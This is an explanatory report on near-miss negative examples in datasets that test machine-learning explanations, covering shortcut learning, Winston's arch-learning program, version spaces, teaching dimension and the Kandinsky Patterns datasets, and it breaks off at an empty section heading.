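# Near-Miss Negative Examples in Datasets for Testing Explanations

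## What a near-miss negative is and why a dataset needs them

In machine learning, a near-miss negative is an image that breaks the rule behind a dataset but looks very similar to the images that follow it. Researchers include near misses in datasets that test explanations, which describe in words or pictures what a trained model responds to. A model that has learned a simpler, wrong rule will often mislabel the near misses, and so will a person who relies on a wrong explanation.

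These datasets are mostly artificial. Their makers choose a rule that classifies every possible image as a positive (it satisfies the rule) or a negative (it does not), then generate images of both kinds. A classifier, usually a neural network, is given the images and their labels but not the rule, and is trained until its own labels agree with the given ones. The criterion it learns is a hypothesis about the rule, and so is any criterion given in an explanation. Photographs offer less certainty because nobody can write out the exact rule that separates, for example, X-rays with a tumour from X-rays without one. Photographs are also harder to alter. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) points out that removing a feature from natural data usually means replacing it with an estimated value, which can introduce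 artefacts. With drawn shapes, the maker can change one property and leave everything else the same.

### One rule and four images

In a dataset where every image shows two shapes, the rule might be "contains a red triangle", and one positive shows a red triangle and a blue circle. A random negative, drawn without regard to any hypothesis, might show two blue circles, which replaces the triangle with a shape of a different colour and outline. A near miss changes only the triangle's colour or only its outline, giving a blue triangle or a red square beside the blue circle.

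An image rules out any hypothesis that gives it the wrong label. The table shows how the rule and six rival hypotheses label the four images.

| Hypothesis | Red triangle, blue circle (positive) | Two blue circles (random negative) | Red square, blue circle (near miss) | Blue triangle, blue circle (near miss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a red triangle (the rule) | yes | no | no | no |
| Contains a blue circle | yes | yes, wrongly | yes, wrongly | yes, wrongly |
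| Contains something red | yes | no | yes, wrongly | no |
| Contains a triangle | yes | no | no | yes, wrongly |
| Contains something red or a triangle | yes | no | yes, wrongly | yes, wrongly |
| Contains something red and contains a triangle | yes | no | no | no |
| Contains a red triangle and a blue circle | yes | no | no | no |

The random negative eliminates only "contains a blue circle", leaving five rivals. The red square eliminates "something red", the blue triangle eliminates "a triangle", and either one eliminates "something red or a triangle". Two wrong hypotheses are still consistent with all four images. "Contains something red and contains a triangle" differs from the rule only in not requiring one shape to be both, so eliminating it takes a further near miss, a red square beside a blue triangle. "Contains a red triangle and a blue circle" is stricter than the rule, so no negative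 can eliminate it.

Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima (2026), in *What Makes a Gavagai?*, state the general principle that, when a concept consists of a set of visible attributes, a negative rules out every candidate concept whose attributes are all present in it. Negatives that share more attributes with a positive therefore rule out many more candidates. A positive with six attributes is compatible with 63 candidate concepts, one for each non-empty selection from the six. A negative that shares one of those attributes rules out one candidate, while a negative that shares five rules out 31. The remaining 32 all include the attribute that the second negative lacks.

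A near-miss negative is an example outside the concept that satisfies a wrong hypothesis somebody, or some network, might plausibly hold. Most people define it by its resemblance to the positives. Rabold et al. (2021), in *Generating Contrastive Explanations for Inductive Logic Programming*, describe a near miss as an example outside the concept that overlaps strongly with the positives. They contrast it with a "far miss" and credit the idea to Patrick Winston, who in 1970 used near misses to teach a program concepts such as "arch". People seem to arrive at the method unprompted. In *Pedagogical learning* (2017), volunteers asked to teach a rule about strings of characters by example often took a positive and lightly edited it, following the zip code 12345 with the non-code 1234. Resemblance is only a guide, though. Forty red squares look nothing like a red triangle beside a blue circle,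 yet they eliminate "contains something red" just as well as one red square does. Because a near miss is always relative to some hypothesis, a dataset covers only the wrong hypotheses that its makers thought of or covered by chance.

### Why high accuracy on random negatives is weak evidence

Suppose a test set contains a thousand images with a red triangle and a thousand with only blue circles. A classifier that responds to anything red will label all two thousand correctly. Redness is a shortcut, a simpler property that gives the right labels on the available data but is not the rule. Adding ten thousand more images of blue circles would not reveal the shortcut, because the classifier would label those correctly too.

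In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) deliberately produced a shortcut. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons using pictures in which stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures made the same way, but its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers controlled for position, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their appearance. At least three criteria separated the stars from the moons in the original pictures: shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). Testing on similar pictures could not show which one the network used. A moon in a star's usual corner is a near-miss negative for a network meant to recognise stars, and it can show whether the network relies on position.

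Shortcuts also occur outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to make fairly good predictions. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025), researchers trained a video model on questions from the same templates as a test of visual understanding. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) still starts from the observation that vision models can have high average accuracy and yet be brittle in this way.

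Whether random negatives catch a shortcut depends on how many properties the rule fixes. Suppose an image holds a single shape with three possible colours and three possible outlines. The rule "red triangle" then has eight kinds of negative, four of which share its colour or its outline. A few random draws from all eight would expose a classifier that checks only for red. Now suppose each shape has six properties with three possible values each, and the rule fixes all six. Only 12 of the 728 kinds of negative differ from the positive in a single property. A classifier that ignored one property would mislabel 2 of the 728 kinds and score 99.7% on evenly sampled negatives, which most people would read as success.

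The choice of score also matters. Datasets often hold more negatives than positives, so a classifier that rejects everything can still have high plain accuracy. With two positives and six negatives, always answering "negative" gives 75%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positives and negatives, is 50% for the same classifier, the level of guessing. But balanced accuracy can also be high when a classifier gets every near miss wrong. If only one negative in ten is a red square and the rest are blue circles, "something red" still has a balanced accuracy of 95%, so it makes sense to report accuracy on near misses separately.

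Ogata and colleagues used photographs of newly described species, keeping the target species fixed and varying how closely the negatives were related to it. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra reached a balanced accuracy of 0.975 when the negatives shared only a phylum with the target, and 0.757 when they came from the same genus. A wrong rule may not explain the whole drop, because close relatives are also harder to tell apart by eye. Ogata and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty at genus level to perception. An error on a near miss can always come from either a wrong rule or a failure to see the difference, which is a good reason to build these tests from plain shapes that any person or model can distinguish.

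### Accepting too much and accepting too little

A hypothesis is over-general if it accepts some negatives and over-specific if it rejects some positives. It can be both. "Contains something red and a circle" accepts the red square beside a blue circle and rejects a red triangle beside a blue square.

Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, built a rule-learning program around this distinction, and one of their examples shows a non-visual near miss. The program must learn what "last letter" means from two positives, (laura, a) and (penelope, e), but "second letter" fits both. The negative (james, e) doesn't rule out "second letter", since the second letter of "james" is a, but (emma, m) does. The program then also discards more general versions of the failed hypothesis, because any rule that accepts everything "second letter" accepts must also accept (emma,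 m). By the same logic, a red square that rules out "something red" also rules out "something red or a triangle" without a separate test.

However, a negative can show that a hypothesis is wrong only if the hypothesis accepts it. "Contains a red triangle and a blue circle" accepts only positives, so it agrees with the rule on every possible negative, including near misses. Only a positive that it rejects, such as a red triangle beside a yellow square, can show that it is wrong. If a dataset's positives are too similar, over-specific hypotheses will pass, even if its near misses are well designed.

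Psychologists found the same asymmetry in experiments on people. In Peter Wason's 1960 task, participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to find the hidden rule by proposing other triples. The rule was "increasing numbers", but many guessed something like "increasing by 2" and tried only triples that fitted their guess, such as 6, 8, 10. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed that no triple that fits this guess can refute it, because everything that increases by 2 also increases. A triple that doesn't fit the guess, such as 2, 4, 7, refutes it at once. They call this a "negative test", but the term can be confusing because 2, 4, 7 satisfies the rule and is therefore a positive example in the vocabulary of datasets.

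Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, gave twelve language models a version of the task with categories in place of numbers. For example, the hidden category might be "animal" and the opening examples all vertebrates, so the natural first guess is too narrow. Models that drew a larger share of their proposed examples from inside their own guess tended to find the hidden category less often (correlation −0.78).

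Klayman and Ha stress that a single mismatch refutes a hypothesis, while any number of matches only leaves it unrefuted. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, in its section *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, calls the set of hypotheses consistent with all the examples so far the version space. Each new example can shrink this set. But if every possible way of sorting images counts as a hypothesis, then for any unseen image, some of the remaining hypotheses will include it and others will exclude it, so the examples alone support no conclusion about new cases. A dataset can therefore "pin down" its rule only within a stated range of hypotheses, such as those that mention one colour and one shape.

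### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

The word "counterfactual" has two uses in this literature, and because both involve slightly altered images it is easy to slide from one to the other. Müller and Holzinger (2019), in *Kandinsky Patterns*, their collection of test datasets made of coloured shapes, call a figure counterfactual for a hypothesis when the hypothesis and the true rule disagree about it. If H is the set of images that the hypothesis accepts and R the set that the rule accepts, the counterfactual figures are

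(H \ R) ∪ (R \ H),

that is, the negatives that the hypothesis wrongly accepts together with the positives that it wrongly rejects. Near-miss negatives of the useful sort lie in H \ R. The definition compares two statements and does not need a trained model at all. Holzinger, Saranti and Mueller (2021), in *KANDINSKYPatterns*, add the remark that "counterfactual" here describes the concept and not the image.

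*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), a paper about automated decisions, defines a counterfactual explanation as a statement that a model returned one result because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those values had been different. Ideally, the change in values is as small as possible. The explanation describes how the model behaves, which may not match how the world works.

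A picture can be a counterfactual explanation without being a counterfactual figure, and vice versa. Suppose a classifier responds to anything red, and a user asks why it labelled the red triangle beside a blue circle as positive. Recolouring the triangle blue flips the classifier's label, so the blue triangle is a counterfactual explanation. It is not a counterfactual figure for "something red", because that hypothesis and the rule both make it a negative. The red square is a counterfactual figure for that hypothesis but not a counterfactual explanation. The classifier still labels it positive, so it explains no change of decision, but the rule makes it a negative, and this disagreement exposes the shortcut.

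### What such images can test

A classifier is the simplest thing to test, because you only have to run it on the near misses and count the errors. Anyone can test a rule stated in words or logic without a neural network, by applying it to each image and comparing the results with the true labels.

An attribution map is a heat map that scores how much each part of an image contributed to a model's output. One common way to obtain the scores is to remove a part and record how far the output falls. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish between judging a map against the features that determine the label and judging it against the features the model uses, and they adopt the second standard. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why with X-rays in which every image of a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A model trained on these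 images will use the cross, so a map that highlights the cross is correct, even though a user who expects to see the tumour will probably think the map is bad.

An accurate map of a positive can also fail to show whether the model follows the rule. Suppose one model follows the rule and another responds to anything red. For the image of a red triangle beside a blue circle, both models' maps should highlight the triangle, because removing it changes both outputs. The red square distinguishes the models, because removing it lowers the output of the model that responds to red and should make little difference to the other.

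Near misses can test a person's understanding in much the same way. Researchers show someone an explanation, take it away, and ask for labels on new images. Someone who concluded "it looks for red" will label the blue circles correctly but mislabel the red square.

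## Winston's arch: near misses as teaching examples

Near misses began as teaching material. In his PhD thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), Patrick Winston presented a program that learned to recognise simple structures built from children's blocks. A teacher showed it one scene at a time and told it whether each was, for instance, an arch.

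### The arch lesson

The program turned each scene into a network in which points stand for blocks and labelled arrows stand for relations such as "supports" and "touches". Minsky and Papert (1971) note in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* that two arches can look quite different and still have the same network, because the network records only relative positions.

In *Lecture 15* of his 2010 MIT course, Winston went through the lesson step by step. The teacher starts with an arch made of two upright blocks (the pillars) with a third (the lintel) lying across them. Its network becomes the program's model of "arch", but the model does not distinguish essential relations from accidental ones. The teacher then shows a near miss in which the lintel no longer rests on the pillars. Only the support relations are missing, so the program changes "supports" to "must support". In another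 near miss, the lintel is back in place but the pillars touch. This is the only difference from the model, so the program adds "must not touch".

The remaining scenes are all arches, and they make the model more general. An arch with a red top shows that the top need not be white. After an arch with a blue top, the program stops restricting the top's colour, because its world has only three colours. When the top is a wedge, the program uses its built-in hierarchy of classes to replace "brick" with a class that also includes wedges. Winston summarises the pattern by saying that examples always generalise the model and near misses always specialise it.

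Minsky and Papert present the example with touching pillars first and reach much the same concept of an arch, two upright blocks that do not touch and that support a prism. They admit that this isn't quite what an adult means by an arch, since it does not mention a passage or a hole. The description would still fit if a fourth block filled the gap, because the pillars would still not touch each other, and the lesson contains no near miss of this kind.

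Positive examples can also make the program overgeneralize. In a lesson on columns, the examples were stacks of three blocks and then a stack of four. The smallest class in the program's memory that contained both numbers was "integer", so it then allowed a column to have any number of blocks. Minsky and Papert say that whether this generalization is rash depends on what other information the program has.

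### Why one difference at a time

If the teacher had shown a scene with the lintel on the ground and the pillars touching, "not an arch" could have meant that the pillars must support the lintel, that they must not touch, or both. In general, if a rule is a list of conditions that must all hold, and a negative differs from a known positive in d respects, any combination of one or more of those differences could explain the negative label. There are 2^d − 1 such combinations, so five differences leave 31 possible explanations and a single difference leaves one.

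Winston's own near miss departs slightly from this principle. Removing the lintel removes two support relations, one for each pillar, but he counts them as one kind of difference, and the program then marks both as required. Strictly, the scene shows only that at least one support is necessary. Showing that an arch needs both would require a scene where the lintel balances on one pillar and the other stands clear.

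When a scene differed from the model in several ways, the program used a ranking of which differences matter most. Minsky and Papert think that support and contact should outrank colour in a world of blocks, but that other subjects would need different rankings. A bad ranking could slow learning or make the program learn the wrong thing.

Close resemblance also helps the program identify which block is which. *The Winston-Plotkin-Young-Linz Learning Program* (Bundy, 1981) documents a later reconstruction of Winston's program by Young, Plotkin and Linz. The reconstruction tries every way of pairing the blocks in a new scene with those in the concept, and keeps the pairing that fits best. This assumes that even the negative examples are almost arches. With a heap of scattered blocks, the best pairing might match a pillar to the lintel, which would make the comparison useless.

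### Narrowing the version space from both ends

Winston's program kept a single model, which made it sensitive to the order of the examples. Minsky and Papert warn that a badly ordered series could put the program, or a child, "irreparably off the track". Young, Plotkin and Linz instead kept two descriptions, a lower bound, which is the most specific description that covers the positive examples, and an upper bound, which is the most general one that excludes the negative examples.

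Bundy illustrates this with the possible relations between a pillar and the lintel. The most general is "any relation", which divides into "separate" and "touch", and "touch" divides into "marries" and "abuts". After the program sees one arch whose pillar marries the lintel, the lower bound is "marries" and the upper bound is still "any relation". If the pillar in the next scene abuts the lintel, the program cannot yet classify the scene. If the teacher calls it an arch, the lower bound rises to "touch", but if the teacher calls it a near miss, the upper bound drops to "marries" and the bounds meet. The program has learned the concept once the bounds meet for every relation.

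Tom Mitchell's work on version spaces, from about the same period, extends this to any hypotheses that can be ordered from specific to general. The most specific and most general hypotheses that fit the examples mark the boundaries of the version space, so a learner does not have to list every hypothesis in between. Positive examples make the specific boundary more general, and negative examples make the general boundary more specific. The order of the examples no longer affects the result, since each example eliminates the same hypotheses whenever it arrives. A negative example with two differences can leave two most general hypotheses, such as "must support" and "must not touch", and the learner has to keep both, while a near miss with one difference leaves only one.

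### The smallest set of examples that identifies a rule

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how few examples a teacher needs. They call a series of examples a teaching sequence if only one rule in a given class is consistent with it. Any learner who picks a rule from the class that fits the examples must then pick the right one, so a secret code between teacher and learner wouldn't help. The teaching dimension of a class is the length of the shortest teaching sequence for the rule that needs the most examples.

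For conjunctions, rules whose conditions must all hold, they give an exact answer. Suppose each image has n yes/no attributes, and the rule fixes r of them, each as either present or absent. If r is smaller than n, the teacher needs exactly r + 2 examples. Two are positives that differ in every irrelevant attribute. The other r are near misses, each made by changing a different relevant attribute in one of the positives. If every attribute is relevant, one positive is enough and the total is n + 1.

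Their worked case has n = 5 and r = 3. To illustrate this with images, suppose each one shows a single shape that is bordered or unbordered, red or blue, large or small, striped or plain, and a triangle or a circle. There are 32 possible images, and the rule is "a red triangle without a border". Each attribute can be required, forbidden or ignored, so the learner starts with 3^5 = 243 possible conjunctions, excluding self-contradictory ones.

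| Image shown | Label | Most specific surviving rule | Most general surviving rule | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small plain red triangle, no border | positive | exactly this image | any image | 32 |
| Large striped red triangle, no border | positive | red triangle, no border | any image | 8 |
| Small plain red triangle with a border | near miss | red triangle, no border | no border | 4 |
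| Small plain blue triangle, no border | near miss | red triangle, no border | red, no border | 2 |
| Small plain red circle, no border | near miss | red triangle, no border | red triangle, no border | 1 |

The number of images needed does not depend on the number of irrelevant attributes. With 20 attributes there are more than a million possible images, but five are still enough to identify a rule with three conditions.

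Goldman and Kearns also prove that no shorter sequence works. With only one positive, the learner could not exclude a rule that also requires one of that example's irrelevant features, such as being small. With fewer than r negatives, the learner could not exclude a rule that contains, for each negative, just one of the true rule's conditions that it breaks. This rule labels every example correctly but lacks at least one condition of the true rule.

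Random images seldom supply every near miss that a rule needs. If a rule has r conditions and each attribute is present in half of all images, independently of the rest, a random image has a 1/2^r chance of breaking one particular condition and no other. With three conditions, it would take about 15 random images on average to see all three kinds of near miss. With ten conditions, it would take about 3,000, while a teacher could teach the rule with 12 chosen images.

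A minimal set has no protection against labeling errors, though. If someone labels the blue triangle a positive by mistake, the five images fit only "a triangle without a border", and the labels are still consistent, so nothing reveals the error. Dataset makers would be wise to include several near misses of each kind.

### Rules that contain "or"

Winston's program learned one model per concept, and every requirement in the model had to hold. Suppose the rule is "a red triangle or a blue circle", and the teacher shows a red triangle as a positive and a blue triangle and a red circle as near misses. A learner of this type marks both red and triangular as required. If the teacher then shows a blue circle as a positive, it violates both requirements, and no conjunction fits all four images.

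Some positives of an "or" rule have no near misses. If the rule is "red or striped", a red striped shape stays positive when it turns blue, and also when it loses its stripes. A learner who changes one attribute at a time would conclude that neither color nor stripes matter.

Goldman and Kearns's results suggest that the difficulty comes less from "or" itself than from not knowing the form of the rule. If the learner knows that the rule is a plain list of alternatives, r + 2 examples are again enough, but this time two are negative and r are positive, and each positive satisfies exactly one alternative. For "red or striped", the positive images are a plain red shape and a striped blue one. So a dataset with an "or" rule needs carefully chosen positives as much as near-miss negatives.

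Longer rules can join several conjunctions with "or". If every condition requires an attribute to be present, Goldman and Kearns teach each conjunction separately, using images that satisfy none of the others. This takes at most one example per condition plus one per conjunction, or six for "red and striped, or large and bordered". The learner must know how many conjunctions there are, because examples can show that another conjunction is needed but can't rule out further ones. If conditions may also forbid attributes and the number of conjunctions has no limit, any image not yet shown could have a conjunction that matches it alone, so the teacher would have to show all 32 images.

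### Near misses without a teacher

The most common complaint about Winston's method is that a teacher who already knows the rule has to design the lesson. McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2015), in *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses*, add that the teacher had to know how the program represented scenes and had to point out which negatives were near misses.

Much of this objection doesn't apply to artificial datasets, because the makers wrote the rule themselves. However, they usually don't know how a neural network represents the images. Turning a triangle from red to blue is one change in the makers' terms, but it may also alter the picture's average brightness, and a network could respond to that.

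A learner can also make its own near misses if someone will label them. Starting from one positive, it changes one attribute at a time and asks whether the result is still positive. This identifies any conjunction with one question per attribute. Counting the first positive, the learner needs six images instead of five in the example above, but 21 instead of five with 20 attributes and three conditions. Goldman and Kearns show that, in general, a learner who asks questions can never be sure of needing fewer examples than the teaching dimension. Once a program has an explicit rule, it can also act as the teacher, as when Rabold and colleagues generate near misses to explain a learned rule to people.

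Minsky and Papert imagine a child who gets the labels from play. The child wants to build an obstacle that a toy car can get through, but not too easily. An arch works, touching pillars block the car, and pillars without a lintel are too easy. Minsky and Papert concede that the child must already be able to build plausible structures, work out why one failed and restore an earlier version.

Other programs learn from a batch of labelled examples that no teacher has arranged. In his lecture, Winston describes one by Ryszard Michalski of the University of Illinois. It starts with a description of one positive example, the seed, and gradually changes that description to cover more positives and fewer negatives. Because the possible changes multiply quickly, it follows only a few promising versions at a time. Given two groups of toy trains, it found that every train in one group had a short car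 with a closed top. Michalski's real interest was soybean diseases, and Winston says the program described them better than the plant pathology books did.

McLure and colleagues brought near misses back into this setting with a program called ALIGN. For each new example, ALIGN searches its memory for similar examples with a different label and treats sufficiently similar pairs as near misses. It then tentatively requires whatever only the positive has and prohibits whatever only the negative has. It can also sort the positives of one concept into several groups, each with its own conditions, which lets it learn some "or" concepts. Since the pairs usually differ in several ways, many of the conditions will be accidental, and ALIGN removes a condition when a later positive in the same group violates it.

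In a test on 44 hand-drawn sketches, including eight arches and eight false arches, the same program reached 55% accuracy without near misses. McLure and colleagues report a 7% improvement with them, or at most three more correct sketches. Near misses helped more in a test on 60 regions circled on maps from a strategy game, where the program had to distinguish landforms such as straits, bays and peninsulas. Accuracy peaked at 77% with near misses and 62% without them. Both figures come from the best of several similarity thresholds, so they probably overstate both versions' accuracy. Neither test shows how well the method would work on a large collection of images.

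## Kandinsky Patterns: figures that falsify a simple hypothesis

McLure and colleagues had only 44 sketches and 60 map regions. A program that draws its own images can produce any number of near misses. In 2019, Müller and Holzinger, of the Medical University of Graz, released such a program with a collection of datasets called Kandinsky Patterns. A journal version of their paper appeared in 2021. The images show circles, squares and triangles in red, blue and yellow, and some are included to reveal when a person or program has settled on too simple a rule.

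The idea for Kandinsky Patterns came from watching pathologists. Holzinger, Kieseberg and Müller describe in *ERCIM News* how pathologists interpret the shapes, colours and groupings in a tissue sample and explain what they see in a written diagnosis. *Generating Explanations for Conceptual Validation of Graph Neural Networks*, which used one of the datasets as a benchmark, calls the patterns a very simplified abstraction of tissue images. The name honours the painter Wassily Kandinsky, who thought yellow belongs with triangles, blue with circles and red with squares. Müller and Holzinger borrow his visual style but do not use this theory, noting that experiments have given it little support.

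### Figures, statements and patterns

A Kandinsky Figure is a square image containing one or more geometric objects, each with a shape, a colour, a size and a position. Objects may not overlap or cross the edge of the image. A person must be able to recognise every object, so the program that draws the figures, Human-Centered AI Lab's *app kandinsky pattern generator*, sets a minimum object size. Because the objects are so plain, people should seldom make the perceptual errors that complicated Ogata and colleagues' results. A neural network may still confuse shapes or colours, so it makes sense to test for that separately.

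A statement s(k) about a figure k is either a function that returns 1 or 0, or a sentence in ordinary language that is true or false of the figure. The function's output may depend only on the figure, so the same figure always gets the same label. A Kandinsky Pattern is the set of all possible figures for which the statement is true. Müller and Holzinger call the statement that defines a dataset's pattern the ground truth, which this report has so far called the rule.

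In Kandinsky Patterns, two statements are equivalent if and only if both give the same pattern. Suppose every figure has four objects. One statement might be "two objects share one shape, the other two share another, and exactly one of these pairs has a single colour", and another "two shapes appear twice each, and the figure contains three different combinations of shape and colour". Both are true of exactly the same figures, so no near miss can show which of them a network uses. *Toward human-level concept learning*, a review of such datasets, reports that AI systems sometimes learn a benchmark's concepts differently from how its designers intended, and recommends deciding beforehand how far to accept this.

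Müller and Holzinger use the word "counterfactual" inconsistently. Their definition, given earlier, covers only the figures on which a hypothesis and the rule disagree, but in a passage on concept learning they call every non-example a counterfactual, which would include random negatives. Holzinger, Kieseberg and Müller use the word for "what if" questions.

### Counting the two-pairs example

In Müller and Holzinger's main example, each figure has four objects. The rule is that the objects can be divided into two pairs, each with matching shapes, and that the colours match in one pair but not in the other. Two red circles, a blue triangle and a yellow triangle satisfy this rule. A simpler hypothesis, h₁, requires only that there are two pairs of objects with the same shape. Two red circles and two blue triangles satisfy h₁ but break the rule, because the colours match in both pairs.

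Müller and Holzinger don't work out how common such figures are, but the count is simple if we ignore size and position. Each object has one of nine combinations of shape and colour, so there are 9^4 = 6,561 ways to fill four places. A figure has "two pairs" if it has two objects of one shape and two of another. There are 3 ways to choose the two shapes and 6 ways to place them, so there are 18 layouts. Each layout has 81 possible colourings. Both pairs are single-coloured in 9 of them, exactly one pair is in 36, and neither is in the other 36.

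| Four objects | Ordered assignments | Rule | h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two same-shape pairs, exactly one with a single colour | 648 | yes | yes |
| Two same-shape pairs, both with a single colour | 162 | no | yes, wrongly |
| Two same-shape pairs, neither with a single colour | 648 | no | yes, wrongly |
| Any other mixture of shapes | 5,103 | no | no |

h₁ wrongly labels 810 of the 5,913 negatives as positive, or about one in seven. A classifier that uses h₁ labels every positive correctly and 86.3% of uniformly drawn negatives correctly, so its balanced accuracy is 93.2%. If all the negatives are near misses for h₁, the classifier's balanced accuracy drops to 50%, the same as guessing.

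Random negatives are still useful here. A set of twenty has about a 95% chance of including at least one that refutes h₁, and one counterexample is enough to reject a rule stated in words. A trained network is harder to judge because it usually makes a few mistakes even when it has learned the right rule. If it scores 93%, you have to look at the errors to tell whether they are mistakes of this kind or the result of following a wrong rule exactly.

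The wording of the rule also affects the count. Four circles can be divided into two pairs with the same shape, and nothing in the sentence forbids this. If we allow it, 180 more assignments become positive, and the balanced accuracy of h₁ changes to 92.4%. For example, two red circles, a blue circle and a yellow circle would be positive if we allow it and negative if we don't. Müller and Holzinger say that a sentence in ordinary language always needs a context. Dataset makers should probably publish the code for their rule as well as the sentence.

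Their other hypothesis, h₂, is too narrow. It requires two triangles of different colours and two circles of the same colour, which covers 108 of the 648 positives. It accepts no negatives, so its balanced accuracy is 58.3% whichever negatives the test contains. Only a positive that h₂ rejects, such as two red squares with a blue and a yellow triangle, can show that it is wrong. It rejects five out of six positives if the dataset's positives are as varied as the rule allows.

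### The three challenges

Müller and Holzinger's paper presents three challenges from *dat kandinsky patterns*, the collection published by the Human-Centered AI Lab. Each challenge has true figures, false figures and a third set that falsifies "a simple hypothesis". In two of the challenges, they describe this third set as "almost true". Holzinger and colleagues call the almost-true figures a novel aspect of the dataset. Near misses go back to Winston, so the novelty, if any, is in offering them as a separate set of images.

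**Objects and Shapes** is the only challenge whose rule the paper states. Because objects may not overlap, each big circle, square or triangle is made up of small objects. A big shape may not contain small objects of its own shape, and each allows only two colours: blue and red in a square, yellow and red in a triangle, yellow and blue in a circle. A big square can therefore contain only blue or red circles and triangles, four of the nine possible combinations of shape and colour.

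The false figures are random, with about as many objects as the true ones, so counting objects won't separate the two sets. But random objects are very unlikely to form a big square, so a classifier could reject nearly all of these figures from the arrangement alone, without learning anything about colours.

Even random objects placed in the outline of a big square would be a weak test. A big square made of ten small objects with random shapes and colours has about a 1.7% chance of containing no small squares, and about a 0.03% chance of both containing none and obeying the colour rule. A classifier that checked for small squares but ignored colour would therefore have a balanced accuracy above 99% on this test. Catching its error reliably requires negatives made by taking a valid big square and turning one object yellow. Random negatives worked much better in the two-pairs example because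 that rule has only a few conditions on four objects.

**Nine Circles** has nine circles in a regular grid. Müller and Holzinger show the images without giving the rule, presumably because finding it is the challenge. *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (2021) gives the rule as three red, three blue and three yellow circles. Of the 3^9 = 19,683 ways to colour the grid, 1,680 satisfy this rule. A classifier that checks only for exactly three red circles would accept all of these and 3,696 others, for a balanced accuracy of 89.7% on uniformly drawn colourings. A grid with three red, four blue and two yellow circles would be a near miss that this classifier wrongly accepts.

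**Blue and Yellow Circles** contains circles of equal size in those two colours. Müller and Holzinger don't state this rule either. Holzinger and colleagues consider this pattern the hardest of the three and suggest that the viewer has to see the circles as a whole instead of one by one.

For the first challenge, Müller and Holzinger say that the third set comes from a simple but invalid hypothesis. A program that draws figures from such a hypothesis must also check each one against the true rule and keep only those that break it, because some figures satisfy both. In the two-pairs example, 648 of the 1,458 assignments that satisfy h₁ also satisfy the true rule, so 44% of figures drawn this way would be positives. For an over-specific hypothesis such as h₂, the program must instead draw figures from the true rule and keep those that violate the hypothesis.

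### Explaining a classification in words

Müller and Holzinger say their main aim is to explain a successful classification in statements people can understand, more than to rank algorithms. They set two problems. The first is to explain a pattern when its rule is unknown and only a limited number of figures are labeled. The second is to write an easily understood sentence that is equivalent to what the classification algorithm does.

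In the Nine Circles and the Blue and Yellow Circles challenges, entrants should train a network to classify the figures and then explain the pattern in natural language. For Objects and Shapes, they should also find the layers and regions of the network that correspond to "small" and "big" shapes and to the restrictions on them. Holzinger and colleagues later changed this to "feature embeddings", meaning the network's internal representations of features, because a layer is part of the architecture and needn't correspond to any concept. They add that several concepts may be entangled in the same representation.

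A sentence can explain the Nine Circles pattern better than an attribution map. In a positive figure, changing the colour of any circle breaks the rule, so an accurate map should highlight all nine about equally. A viewer would learn from it that every circle matters, but not that there must be three of each colour. The sentence "there are three circles of each colour" gives the viewer that rule, and anyone can test it on new figures.

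When testing a verbal explanation of a classifier, it is easy to confuse whether the explanation matches the classifier with whether the classifier matches the true label. Suppose the explanation is that the classifier accepts figures with two same-shape pairs. For a figure with two red circles and two blue triangles, the explanation predicts "positive", but the true label is negative. If the classifier outputs "negative", the explanation misdescribes it. If it outputs "positive", the explanation passes this check and the classifier is wrong. On most random negatives, the explanation, the classifier and the label would all agree in either case.

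Müller and Holzinger blur this distinction when they write that an explanation "can be seen as the successful classification algorithm" of a pattern. An algorithm may classify every figure correctly while the sentence that supposedly describes it is wrong, and a sentence may perfectly describe a faulty algorithm. Researchers who use the almost-true figures to test explanations should record both the true label of each figure and the classifier's answer.

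### What people and machines did with the patterns

*KANDINSKY Patterns as IQ-Test for Machine Learning* (Holzinger, Kickmeier-Rust and Müller, 2019) reports preliminary results from an online study in which 271 participants explained images. Most explanations relied on the shape, colour and size of individual objects and on the number of objects. Participants were much less likely to compare objects, for example by saying that there were more of one kind or that one was bigger, and they hardly ever mentioned location.

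The study shows which features people tend to use in explanations, not whether their explanations were right. If people mostly think in terms of shape, colour, size and number, designers of near misses should test simple hypotheses about those features first when the explanations are for people. A network may rely on other features. The network that Geirhos and colleagues trained on stars and moons used position, which played almost no part in the participants' explanations, so a designer guided only by human guesses would probably overlook that shortcut.

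Holzinger, Kickmeier-Rust and Müller left the comparison with machine explanations as the next step. Müller and Holzinger's original paper gives no scores for classifiers or people on its challenges. In 2021, Holzinger and colleagues still listed measuring how well people describe and distinguish the patterns as future work. They also wanted dedicated ways to split the data into training and test sets. So the original papers offer definitions and images but no evidence that the almost-true figures are harder than the false ones for people or machines.

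Later researchers did not always include the near misses when they tested systems on Kandinsky tasks. *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* used Nine Circles but left out the almost-true figures to simplify the problem. A high score on that version shows that a system can separate the true figures from the ordinary false ones, but a system that counted only the red circles could also do fairly well.

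### Who chooses the simple hypothesis

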